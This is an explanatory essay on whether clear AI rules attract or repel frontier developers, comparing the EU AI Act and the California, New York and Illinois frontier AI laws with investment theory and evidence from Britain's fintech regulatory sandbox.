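# Does clear AI regulation attract or repel frontier developers?

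## What would it mean for a rule to attract or repel an AI developer?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union and three American states have passed laws aimed at them since 2024, and governments considering their own laws hear opposite predictions. Some people expect clear rules to attract developers, because a company can invest with more confidence once it knows what the law requires. Others expect rules to drive developers out, because compliance costs money and some other government will usually demand less.

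Both predictions have supporters. President Trump claimed in his December 2025 order on state AI laws that excessive state regulation would thwart innovation and leave companies facing 50 different regimes, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Anthropic's Donny Greenberg argued for predictability before a European Parliament committee in July 2026. He said the company was working with the US government towards a sustainable framework that its customers and other governments could rely on, White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Some people hold both views. Thierer, in his testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, asked for "a clear national policy framework" and warned against states that import European-style regulation. He wants rules that are both clear and light, and a rule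 can be one without the other.

### Clarity, stringency and discretion

Legal certainty, or clarity, is how well a firm can predict what the law requires and how officials will enforce it. Stringency is how much a rule costs firms or forbids, however well it is drafted. A law that banned training any model above a stated amount of computing power would be clear but very stringent. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is closer to vague and mild. It mainly requires large developers to publish documents about how they manage risk. A year after it passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed some basic choices facing the state, including which companies such policies should cover and how detailed the published documents should be.

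Rules can also be both strict and unclear. The EU AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and companies were due to comply by August 2026. But the technical standards for demonstrating compliance were not ready, which the law firm Cooley describes as "genuine legal uncertainty". The EU then moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay temporarily reduces the burden of compliance and also allows time to finish the standards. If investment in European AI rose afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the lighter burden or the clearer rules had caused it.

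Discretion is an authority's power to decide case by case without published criteria. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models, Mythos and Fable. White reports that the Department of Commerce had lifted the restriction by mid-July, after Anthropic worked to address the government's concerns. A published rule with the same content would have been just as strict for Anthropic, but other developers could have used it to judge whether their next model was covered.

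Governments have a reason to keep some room for judgment, since a fixed definition of a "frontier" model goes out of date. A broad definition burdens relatively benign models, according to Michelle Lopes Maldonado in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). More efficient training can also put dangerous capabilities into smaller models, which a narrow definition may miss. The EU lets its AI Office designate a model below the numerical threshold as a systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). That power keeps the law up to date, but it can disrupt the plans of developers who relied on the threshold.

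### What can move

A large AI company can come to a country in one sense and leave it in another, because its parts can be in different places. Its legal seat, the jurisdiction whose company law governs it, can change through paperwork without any staff relocating. Its headquarters is where the executives work. Research staff are harder to move because they have families, visas and other employers nearby. Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, rarely moves once a company has built it, but the next data centre can go elsewhere. Product releases are the most mobile, since a developer can offer a service in one country and not in another. Investment can also move without any company relocating, if funds back a rival abroad instead of a firm at home.

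Offices, data centres and product releases need not move together, and governments want them for different reasons. Offices bring jobs and tax revenue, data centres bring construction and heavy electricity demand, and product releases give residents access to the technology. A government that counts new offices could record a success in the same year that its residents wait months for a new model. Counting departures would also miss most effects, because a company that dislikes a rule is more likely to put its next office elsewhere than to close the one it has, and companies do not announce offices they decided against opening.

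### Location-based and market-based rules

A location-based rule applies because a firm or its activity is in the territory. Planning rules for data centres and most employment law are location-based, so a firm can escape them by moving out. A market-based rule applies because a firm serves customers in the territory, wherever the firm is based. The EU AI Act is largely market-based. As Cooley explains, it covers any provider that places AI on the EU market, and also cases where people use a system's output in the EU. A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would owe the same duties as long as it kept its European customers. It could escape them only by giving up those customers, so if a strict market-based rule repels developers, the first sign should be that they withhold products from that market rather than close offices there.

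New York's law can apply because of where a developer works or where its customers are. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use. The law therefore covers a company with customers in New York but no staff there, as well as a company with a laboratory in Manhattan that sells nothing locally. A developer with both would have to close the laboratory and cut off the customers to escape the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same words for its registration duty.

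Withdrawing from California, New York and Illinois would be expensive for a developer. Lawmakers say the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). The figure comes from people promoting the law, but even half of it would be a lot of revenue to give up. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy their models in those states along with the rest of the country.

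Kevin Frazier, writing on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, gives a technical reason why one state's AI rule affects other states. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs bound for California, but training a second frontier model to suit one state is "a billion dollar undertaking". Any state rule that changes how a developer trains its model will therefore change the model that everyone else receives. Frazier intends this as a criticism of state regulation, and it is strongest against rules that dictate what happens in training. Current state laws mostly require documents and reports, which a company can produce without training a second model. His point also weakens the threat to leave, because a developer that moves its researchers to Texas but keeps selling in New York must still follow New York's law.

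### How researchers measure an effect

Companies open and close offices for many reasons, so a count before and after a law proves little. Economists often turn to difference-in-differences, which compares the change among affected firms with the change among similar unaffected ones. Suppose that one state adopts an AI rule, a similar state does not, and a researcher counts the new AI firms in each:

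| | Year before the rule | Year after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 100 | 120 |
| Similar state without it | 90 | 120 |

The state with the rule gained 20 firms, but the state without one gained 30 over the same period, so it would be misleading to judge the rule by the first row alone. The estimated effect is (120 − 100) − (120 − 90) = −10, meaning that the state with the rule ended up with ten fewer new firms than it would have had otherwise.

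The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both states would have gained the same number of firms without the rule. Researchers cannot observe that, so they check whether the two states gained firms at similar rates in earlier years. The method also goes wrong when firms relocate from one state to the other. If both states would have gained 25 firms, but the rule led five founders to set up across the border, the first state would gain 20 and the second 30, as in the table. The estimate would still be −10, although the first state lost only five firms and the country as a whole lost none.

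Choosing the "year before" a law is also a matter of judgment, because a company might react at any of several stages. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December and signed an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The estimate also covers the whole law, so it cannot separate the effect of clarity from the effect of stringency unless the researcher finds two laws that differ in only one of them.

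This method works poorly for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models from two developers above the state laws' computing threshold as of May 2026. Outside estimates probably miss models whose makers disclose little, but the full list of companies is still short. A market-based rule also applies to all of them, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The method is better suited to financial technology and cryptocurrency, which have hundreds of firms across many jurisdictions.

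### What the main AI rules require

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. According to CSIS, providers of models trained with at least 10^23 computing operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that reach 10^25 operations, or that the AI Office designates, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail, including incident-reporting deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for lesser harms.

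The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The amendments that postponed the high-risk duties do not directly affect these powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the amendments were still a proposal. The same article cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Developers therefore know the maximum fine but have little basis for guessing how often the Commission will impose it.

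The three state laws share a template. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents.

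| Law | Threshold for the fullest duties | Deadline for incident reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | 2 to 15 days by severity (Code of Practice) | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
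| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The states' rules differ slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of topics (the text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). The final version of New York's law requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the dates). Illinois goes furthest and is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model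 there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. That is some evidence that they find it acceptable, though endorsing a bill commits a company to far less than opening an office.

Penalties in New York and Illinois stop at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be $300 million. Among other violations, New York and Illinois penalize a developer for failing to follow its own published framework, so the developer partly chooses how strict its obligations will be. John Bailey defends this general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The approach also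 makes it harder to learn from these laws whether regulation attracts or repels developers. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. If none of them leaves California over SB 53, that will show little about how they would respond to a law requiring something they did not already do.

It is also unclear how long the state laws will last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. In late November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, was still contesting federal attempts to override the states (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). The November elections changed the prospects but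 did not settle them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, sees an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress, but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue and thinks a federal standard is possible. New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal standard by letting developers satisfy certain state duties through compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Illinois will accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits, so a federal law without them would leave the state's audit requirement in place unless Congress expressly overrode it.

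## Why might clear rules draw firms in, and why might they push them out?

A developer deciding today whether to build in Illinois cannot know whether state law, federal law or both will govern it in two years, so it could delay the decision. Economists' theory of when delaying is worthwhile is the main reason to expect clear rules to attract investment. But clear rules also have other effects, some of which drive firms away.

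### Waiting for the rule

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explained why a firm that can delay an investment but cannot get its money back should not follow the rule taught to business students, which is to invest when expected returns exceed cost. By investing now, the firm gives up the chance to learn more first, and that chance has value. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied the same reasoning to hiring and developing new products.

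Suppose a project costs 100. It will return 130 if the government adopts a mild rule and 90 if it adopts a strict one. The two rules are equally likely, and the government will decide in a year.

- Invest now: 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 90 − 100 = 10
- Wait a year: 0.5 × (130 − 100) / 1.1 = 13.6

A firm that waits will invest only if the rule turns out mild. It then gains 30 a year later, so the formula divides the gain by 1.1 to apply a 10% discount rate. If the rule is strict, the firm keeps its money. Waiting is worth more than investing now, so the firm waits even though the project looks profitable.

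Now suppose the government settles the rule today and the return is a certain 110. The average return is the same as before, but the firm has nothing left to learn by waiting, so it invests at once. If the settled rule instead makes the return a certain 90, the firm stays out for good. Clarity ends the waiting in both cases, but whether the firm invests depends on the content of the rule.

Announcing the rule a year early would change when this firm invests, but not whether it eventually does. Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2013) models a one-off tax change and finds a similar pattern. Firms stop investing while the change is uncertain, then carry out their postponed projects in a temporary boom. Some of the investment that follows a new law would therefore have happened anyway, and a researcher who stops counting after a year will overestimate the law's effect.

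The delay can become a permanent loss if another country has already settled its rules. Suppose the same firm could build abroad for a certain return of 127, so that building there now is worth 27. Waiting a year and then choosing the better country is worth 0.5 × (30 + 27) / 1.1 = 25.9, so the firm goes abroad. If its own government had announced the mild rule today, the firm would have stayed and earned 30.

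The effect of uncertainty depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If the strict rule left a return of 98 instead of 90, investing now would be worth 14 and the firm would not wait. The general condition, given by Bernanke (1980) in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, is that a firm should invest only when delay would cost it more than the information gained by waiting is worth. That information can be worth a lot. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) reports simulations in which it was sometimes best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. But uncertainty about a law that mostly requires documents, as California's does, should not hold up many data centres.

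Competition also shortens the wait. Pindyck makes an exception for a firm that expects a rival to enter a market with room for only one. If a year's delay let a rival take a fifth of the return in the first example, the mild rule would yield 104 instead of 130, and waiting would be worth only 1.8. Frontier developers compete closely, so unclear rules should delay them less than, say, an electricity company with a local monopoly. The theory also fits decisions to build data centres better than decisions to release products, because a developer cannot easily recover the cost of a data centre but can withdraw a product, though it might still owe a fine for the time the product was on sale.

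There is some evidence that firms behave this way. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* found that greater uncertainty went with lower investment among US manufacturers, but it studied uncertainty in general, not uncertainty about regulation.

Pindyck concluded that a government wanting more investment might gain more from stability and credibility than from tax incentives or lower interest rates. The EU has recently made its deadlines less credible. The regulation postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to apply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Companies that had put off preparing saved some money compared with those that had prepared on time and spent earlier than they needed to. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues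 that the EU mostly gained time and left the Act's underlying problems in place. A company that agrees has reason to expect more changes before the new deadline in December 2027, and so to keep waiting.

### A licence as a mark of quality

A strict rule can attract firms if it helps investors and customers tell good firms from bad ones. Suppose half the firms in a new industry are sound and worth 100 each, the other half are worth 40, and investors cannot tell which are which. Investors will pay about 70 for any of them. A regulator then introduces a licence that costs 20 and that only sound firms can get. Investors will now pay 100 for a licensed firm, which leaves it with 80 after the cost of the licence, about 10 more than without the rule. If the regulator relaxed the test until every firm passed, investors would go back to paying 70, and firms would bear the cost of the licence without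 any benefit.

In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes a real example of such a signal, in which a company reassures investors by listing its shares on an exchange with stricter reporting requirements. Countries may do something similar. Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) cites the political scientist Beth Simmons, who argued that countries with lenient banking and accounting standards have an incentive to adopt stricter ones to attract foreign capital. But the burden of stricter rules can also outweigh the benefit of the signal. The United States tightened its corporate governance rules in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and Bradford notes that scholars still disagreed over whether the law had raised standards worldwide or driven foreign companies off American exchanges.

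Certification should matter most to little-known firms. A start-up may need a regulator's approval before a bank will meet with it. OpenAI and Google do not, although a hospital might still want independent evidence that a particular model is safe to use.

### Compliance costs and firm size

Some compliance costs are about the same for firms of any size. If a licence required lawyers, audits and reports costing $2 million a year, it would take 20% of revenue from a firm earning $10 million, but 0.02% from one earning $10 billion. The same rule could close the first firm and barely affect the second. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion piece that favours strong AI rules, accepts that poorly designed ones burden smaller companies without compliance teams, though it does not measure the burden.

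Large firms may welcome a costly rule because it reduces their competition. This explanation does not fit the Illinois law that OpenAI and Anthropic supported, because its main duties do not apply to smaller developers. It fits better where a government requires every developer to hold the same licence.

Bradford separates the one-off cost of adapting to a market's rules from the recurring cost of complying with them. A costly licence may do more to keep new firms out than to drive existing ones away, because firms that have already paid the one-off cost cannot recover it by leaving. The costs also multiply when a firm needs a separate licence in every country. Passporting, the right to serve a whole bloc with a licence from one member country, lets a small firm pay the one-off cost only once.

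### When clarity is bad news

Some firms benefit from uncertainty about whether a law covers them. In ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe governments that tolerate evasion because they lack the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes. A firm that expects this tolerance to last may invest without waiting for clear rules.

In the first example, suppose the firm believed there was an 80% chance that regulators would leave it alone. Investing now would be worth 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 90 − 100 = 22, and waiting would be worth 0.8 × 30 / 1.1 = 21.8, so the firm would narrowly prefer to invest now. If the regulator then announced that the strict rule applied, the firm would regret investing and might close. If the regulator had made clear from the start that the strict rule applied, the firm would not have opened.

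A single announcement can bring in firms that were waiting for clear rules and drive out firms that were relying on the ambiguity. The total number of firms might hardly change, even if many firms are replaced by others. Clarity would not explain every departure, since some of the firms that left would have stayed if the clear rules had been favourable.

### When it pays to move

Disliking a rule is not enough to make a firm move. Over the period it is planning for, moving pays only if:

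savings from lighter rules > moving costs + profit from lost customers + value of lost talent and suppliers

A government can also restrict or forbid the move, in which case the firm's own calculation no longer settles the matter.

A company can move its legal seat at little cost. According to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, companies needed unanimous shareholder approval to leave Delaware until 2022, when the requirement fell to a simple majority. Tesla and SpaceX have since reincorporated in Texas, and Dropbox was moving its seat to Nevada. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes, so it could lose substantial revenue from these moves even if no employees relocate. The article notes that headquarters, managers and the need to do business in major markets still tie companies to places. It also suggests that AI will loosen these ties, because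 software agents can move between data centres more easily than staff can relocate.

Evidence from environmental regulation supports the idea that the cost of moving affects whether rules push firms out. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2014), a review of the research, found that such rules can slightly reduce employment, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Job losses were more likely between regions of one country, where relocation is easier, than between countries. An AI rule in one American state should therefore cause more offices to move than an equally costly national rule, if developers can escape the state rule by leaving.

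Under a market-based rule, a developer saves nothing by relocating unless it also gives up its customers in that market. A new data centre has no moving costs, so even modest savings on complying with a location-based rule could decide where a company builds it.

### Many small jurisdictions or one large market

If moving were free, firms could settle wherever they liked the rules. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, set out the classic version of this idea, in which households choose between towns with different taxes and services. A family that wants good schools picks one town, a golfer picks another, and each reveals by moving what they are willing to pay for. Applied to firms, the theory suggests that competition between governments would produce a variety of rules. An AI company selling to hospitals might choose a strict jurisdiction to get the licence it offers,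 while a games company might choose a lenient one.

Tiebout acknowledged that his theory depends on many assumptions, including that people move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from, and that no town's services affect its neighbours. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, showed that a rigorous version of the theory works only under very special assumptions, which make public services essentially private goods. Without those assumptions, people might never settle into a stable pattern, or might settle into one where some could be made better off without making anyone worse off. For AI, the assumption about neighbours is especially doubtful, because a dangerous model trained under one government's weak rules could harm people anywhere. Tiebout observed that a town suffers when the next town has inadequate law enforcement,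 and accepted that large spillovers might justify joint government.

Firms also have few markets as large as California or the EU to choose from. The political scientist David Vogel argued that strict rules in a large market can spread elsewhere instead of driving firms away. He explained in WVTF's *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (2022) that manufacturers who want to sell in California, and don't want to make a separate product for other markets, will build everything to California's standards. Californians accounted for roughly one in eight dollars of US consumer spending in 2020. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with this pattern in car emission standards, using data on developing countries that export vehicles and parts to countries with stricter standards.

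Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, tested the idea more broadly by comparing what each American state's pollution rules cost industry from 1977 to 1994. They found that California's example had at most a minor influence on other states. The two results are compatible because California's car standards apply to any car sold there, wherever it was built, but its pollution rules don't apply to factories in other states.

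Bradford extended Vogel's argument to the EU and called the result the Brussels effect, which has five conditions. The government needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. It must also regulate something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers, who are less mobile than capital. Finally, firms must find it impractical or unprofitable to offer different versions of a product in different places. Dow Chemical met the last condition when it brought its entire output into line with EU chemicals law. The first condition did not hold for American carmakers when the EU regulated the recycling of old vehicles. They sold almost no cars in Europe and largely ignored the rule, while Japanese and Korean makers adapted.

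Bradford also distinguishes between companies adopting EU rules worldwide and foreign governments copying them into law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early study of the proposed AI Act, assessed the two separately and for different types of AI system, since parts of a single law may spread in different ways. Frontier models fit the condition that separate versions be impractical fairly well, given Frazier's point about the cost of training a second model. Paperwork and product features do not fit it, since a developer can switch off a feature for European users alone.

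The main objection is that the EU may no longer have the will to regulate strictly. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* describes a "Washington Pull" towards lighter rules, with the US commerce secretary tying relief on steel and aluminium tariffs to further changes in Europe's digital laws. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) judges that the June 2026 vote to amend the AI Act weakened the EU's position as a global standard setter. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the Brussels Effect will work for AI at all, partly because companies can keep their newest models out of Europe. Bradford had assumed that firms would rarely give up the whole market, but they lose much less if they protest by holding back one product for a few months.

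The Brussels Times counters with a survey of almost 3,000 companies. Of those that cite the AI Act in their public disclosures, nearly half have their headquarters outside the EU. This is good evidence that non-EU companies take notice of the law, but it does not show that any of them apply it to customers outside the EU.

### Could strict rules pay for themselves?

The mechanisms so far treat compliance as a cost that something else might outweigh. Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that well-designed environmental rules can push firms into innovations that partly or fully cover the cost of complying. This became known as the Porter hypothesis, after the economist Michael Porter. One of their cases is the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jeweller that faced closure for breaking its water discharge permits. It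 spent $220,000 on a system that recycled all its water, instead of about $500,000 on a conventional treatment plant, and then saved over $115,000 a year.

Clarity matters to this argument because, they write, "Greater certainty encourages investment in any area." They suggest that regulators commit to keeping a standard for, say, five years. That is a long commitment in AI, where governments want room to update their definitions as models change. They also think strict rules can help, because a firm can meet a lax rule with a minor fix but may have to redesign its process to meet a strict one.

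Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such savings are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of pollution control. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and the estimated savings were less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde complain that standard cost studies leave out the benefits of innovation, but they concede that nobody had tabulated those benefits broadly. Palmer and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a collection of success stories cannot show what happens to the average firm.

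Porter and van der Linde also cite a survey of more than 100 studies that found little evidence of a large adverse effect of US environmental rules on competitiveness, and a separate study that found no statistically significant movement offshore by firms in polluting industries. Rules can therefore cost firms money without driving them abroad. The rival pollution haven hypothesis predicts that regulated industries will move abroad or close in the face of foreign competition. The OECD, discussing both hypotheses, calls the theory ambiguous, so the question has to be settled by evidence.

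### Predictions to test

Several of these explanations could account for a rise or fall in the number of firms after a new rule, so it is more informative to look at which firms responded and when.

| If this explanation is right | Researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Firms were waiting for the rule | Investment rises soon after the government settles it, most of all in projects that are hard to reverse, and then eases |
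| A licence certifies quality | Approved firms raise more money than similar firms without approval, and little-known firms gain most |
| Fixed compliance costs dominate | Small firms leave or stop arriving while large ones stay |
| The rule ended a profitable ambiguity | Firms of all sizes leave around the announcement, mainly those with the newly restricted product |
| Moving costs hold firms in place | Legal seats and new projects move well before existing offices do |
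| A large market exports its rules | Firms keep selling there and apply its standard elsewhere |

To show that clarity itself attracts firms, a study would have to find that investment rises after a rule is settled even when the rule is no milder than firms had expected. If the rule is milder, firms may be responding to its content instead. The opposite claim, that strict rules repel firms, is weaker if companies complain about a rule but stay once it is clear.

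Certification is the easiest of these explanations to test because some regulators have approved certain firms and rejected others that applied at the same time.

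## Did fintech sandboxes bring in firms and money?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the world's first regulatory sandbox in 2016. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). The British sandbox has had the most participants, and economists have studied it most closely.

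### How the British sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets five conditions for applicants. The product must fall within the FCA's remit and be meant for the UK market, be a genuine innovation, benefit consumers, be ready to test and need the regulator's support. Staff check each application, and a panel of senior officials decides. A firm that needs a licence for its test gets a restricted one. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* gives these times:

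| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Eligibility check | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Panel review | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Restricted licence, if the firm needs one | 6 to 12 months |
| Test | Up to 6 months |

A firm without a licence may wait about a year before its test begins. A case officer helps each firm design the test and its safeguards, explains which rules apply and puts it in touch with the FCA's specialists. The firm sends in a final report within three months of finishing the test. If it had a restricted licence and wants to carry on, it applies to have the restrictions removed. Other firms agree with the FCA that they don't need a licence, or change their business model.

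A sandbox like this offers both clarity and leniency. The case officer makes the rules easier to predict, and the restricted licence lets a firm start trading on a small scale. If participants raise more money, either could be the reason.

Firms entered the FCA's sandbox in cohorts of about 25, roughly twice a year, during the years that researchers have studied. The FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants by 2019 (Goo and Heo, 2020, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*).

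### Did participants raise more money?

The FCA reported in an early review of its sandbox that at least 40% of the firms that completed tests in the first cohort received investment during or after them, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar firms raised money outside the sandbox.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison using the dates on which the cohorts entered. For example, if one start-up entered in November 2016 and another in July 2018, only the first was in the sandbox throughout 2017, but the FCA eventually accepted both. Comparing how their funding changed, a form of difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any lasting difference between firms that the FCA accepts and firms that it does not. The study followed 56 start-ups, quarter by quarter, from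 2014 to mid-2019. Its main analysis excluded participants belonging to large companies, such as Lloyds and HSBC.

In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers report that a start-up's chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2% after it entered the sandbox, an increase of about 50%. The amount raised went up by about 15%, which they put at $700,000 for an average deal. They got almost the same results when they compared 54 of the start-ups with 158 fintechs of similar age, industry and location that never entered. The version published in 2024, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, adds that participants were more likely to survive and obtain patents.

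The 15% figure is harder to interpret than the 50% one. Because start-ups raise nothing in most quarters, the study measures funding as the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the change in that logarithm depends on whether the researcher counts in dollars or thousands of dollars, so it can't reliably be read as a percentage.

The boost was also temporary, peaking in the third quarter after entry and fading within about two years. As in Stokey's model, some of the money might have arrived later anyway, although getting it sooner could save a start-up that was about to run out of cash.

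### Approval or advice?

Cornelli and colleagues considered three reasons why investors might favour sandbox firms. Joining a sandbox might bring publicity, certify that a firm is good, or reduce the cost and uncertainty of dealing with regulation.

Several results fit the idea that admission to the sandbox certifies a firm to investors. Young firms gained the most, and firms belonging to large companies did not gain. Deals after entry included about 30% more first-time investors, who know less about a firm than its existing backers do. The share of American investors also rose, although the rise for foreign investors as a whole was not statistically significant in the 2020 version. The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters, before a six-month test would have finished, so many investors were apparently reacting to the FCA's decision to admit the firm rather than to its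 test results.

The evidence that advice helped is that firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law saw a smaller increase in funding after entry, presumably because they had less need of a case officer to explain the rules. This is the study's best evidence that clarity itself matters, since all the firms faced the same rules but differed in how well they already understood them. But the study describes these executives as including people from the financial sector, who may already have known investors. If so, the FCA's approval would also have helped them less.

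Regulators can also give advice without running a sandbox. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a critical review of the first decade, cites a 2019 report by a UN adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre. The report found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test, and that an advice office might get similar results for less money. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated what running a sandbox would take. If advice provides most of a sandbox's benefit, a government can attract investment by explaining its rules, without relaxing them.

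However, a case officer's private answer helps only the firm that receives it. Allen notes that regulators often have few established criteria for choosing participants, so admission is largely discretionary. The special treatment can also continue after the test ends. Allen cites research by the law professor Doug Sarro, who found that Canadian regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee crypto trading platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox.

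### A study that found no boost

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. They paired each sandbox start-up with a fast-growing British company from the same industry, founded in the same year. The sandbox companies were larger, with 22 employees on average against 11. They also raised money more often, in 17.4% of quarters against 12.8%. But they had been raising it at least as often before they entered:

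| | Share of quarters in which companies raised capital |
|---|---|
| Paired companies outside the sandbox | 12.8% |
| Sandbox companies before entry | 19.6% |
| Sandbox companies after entry | 16.2% |

Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mainly selected better companies. They found no evidence that participants did better after entry, even when they compared early cohorts with later ones, as Cornelli and colleagues had.

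The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues had fundraising records for only 38 sandbox companies in their main comparison. After they adjusted for industry and date, the margin of error on the change after entry ran from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6. That range includes the other study's 3.1-point rise, but not a 50% increase on a starting rate of 19.6%, which would be almost 10 points. The starting rates differ so much that the two samples probably contain rather different companies. Hellmann and colleagues also suggest that some of the disagreement comes from how each team adjusted for company age and location.

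Cornelli and colleagues may also have overestimated the effect because the FCA admits firms when they are ready to test. A start-up about to launch a product is likely to be looking for money at the same time, while a firm that entered 18 months later was probably not ready yet. They found that early and late entrants had similar funding trends before entry, which makes a gradual build-up unlikely, but a launch and a funding round could still have coincided.

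A better test would compare accepted firms with those the FCA narrowly rejected, because both groups thought they were ready. Neither study made this comparison, even though the FCA turned away more than 250 applicants. The sandbox probably helped little-known firms raise money sooner, since the pattern across firms closely fits that explanation, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the 50% figure implies.

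### Did other firms benefit?

A sandbox could also help firms that never enter it. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Founders of similar platforms then knew that the FCA would probably accept the same arrangement from them.

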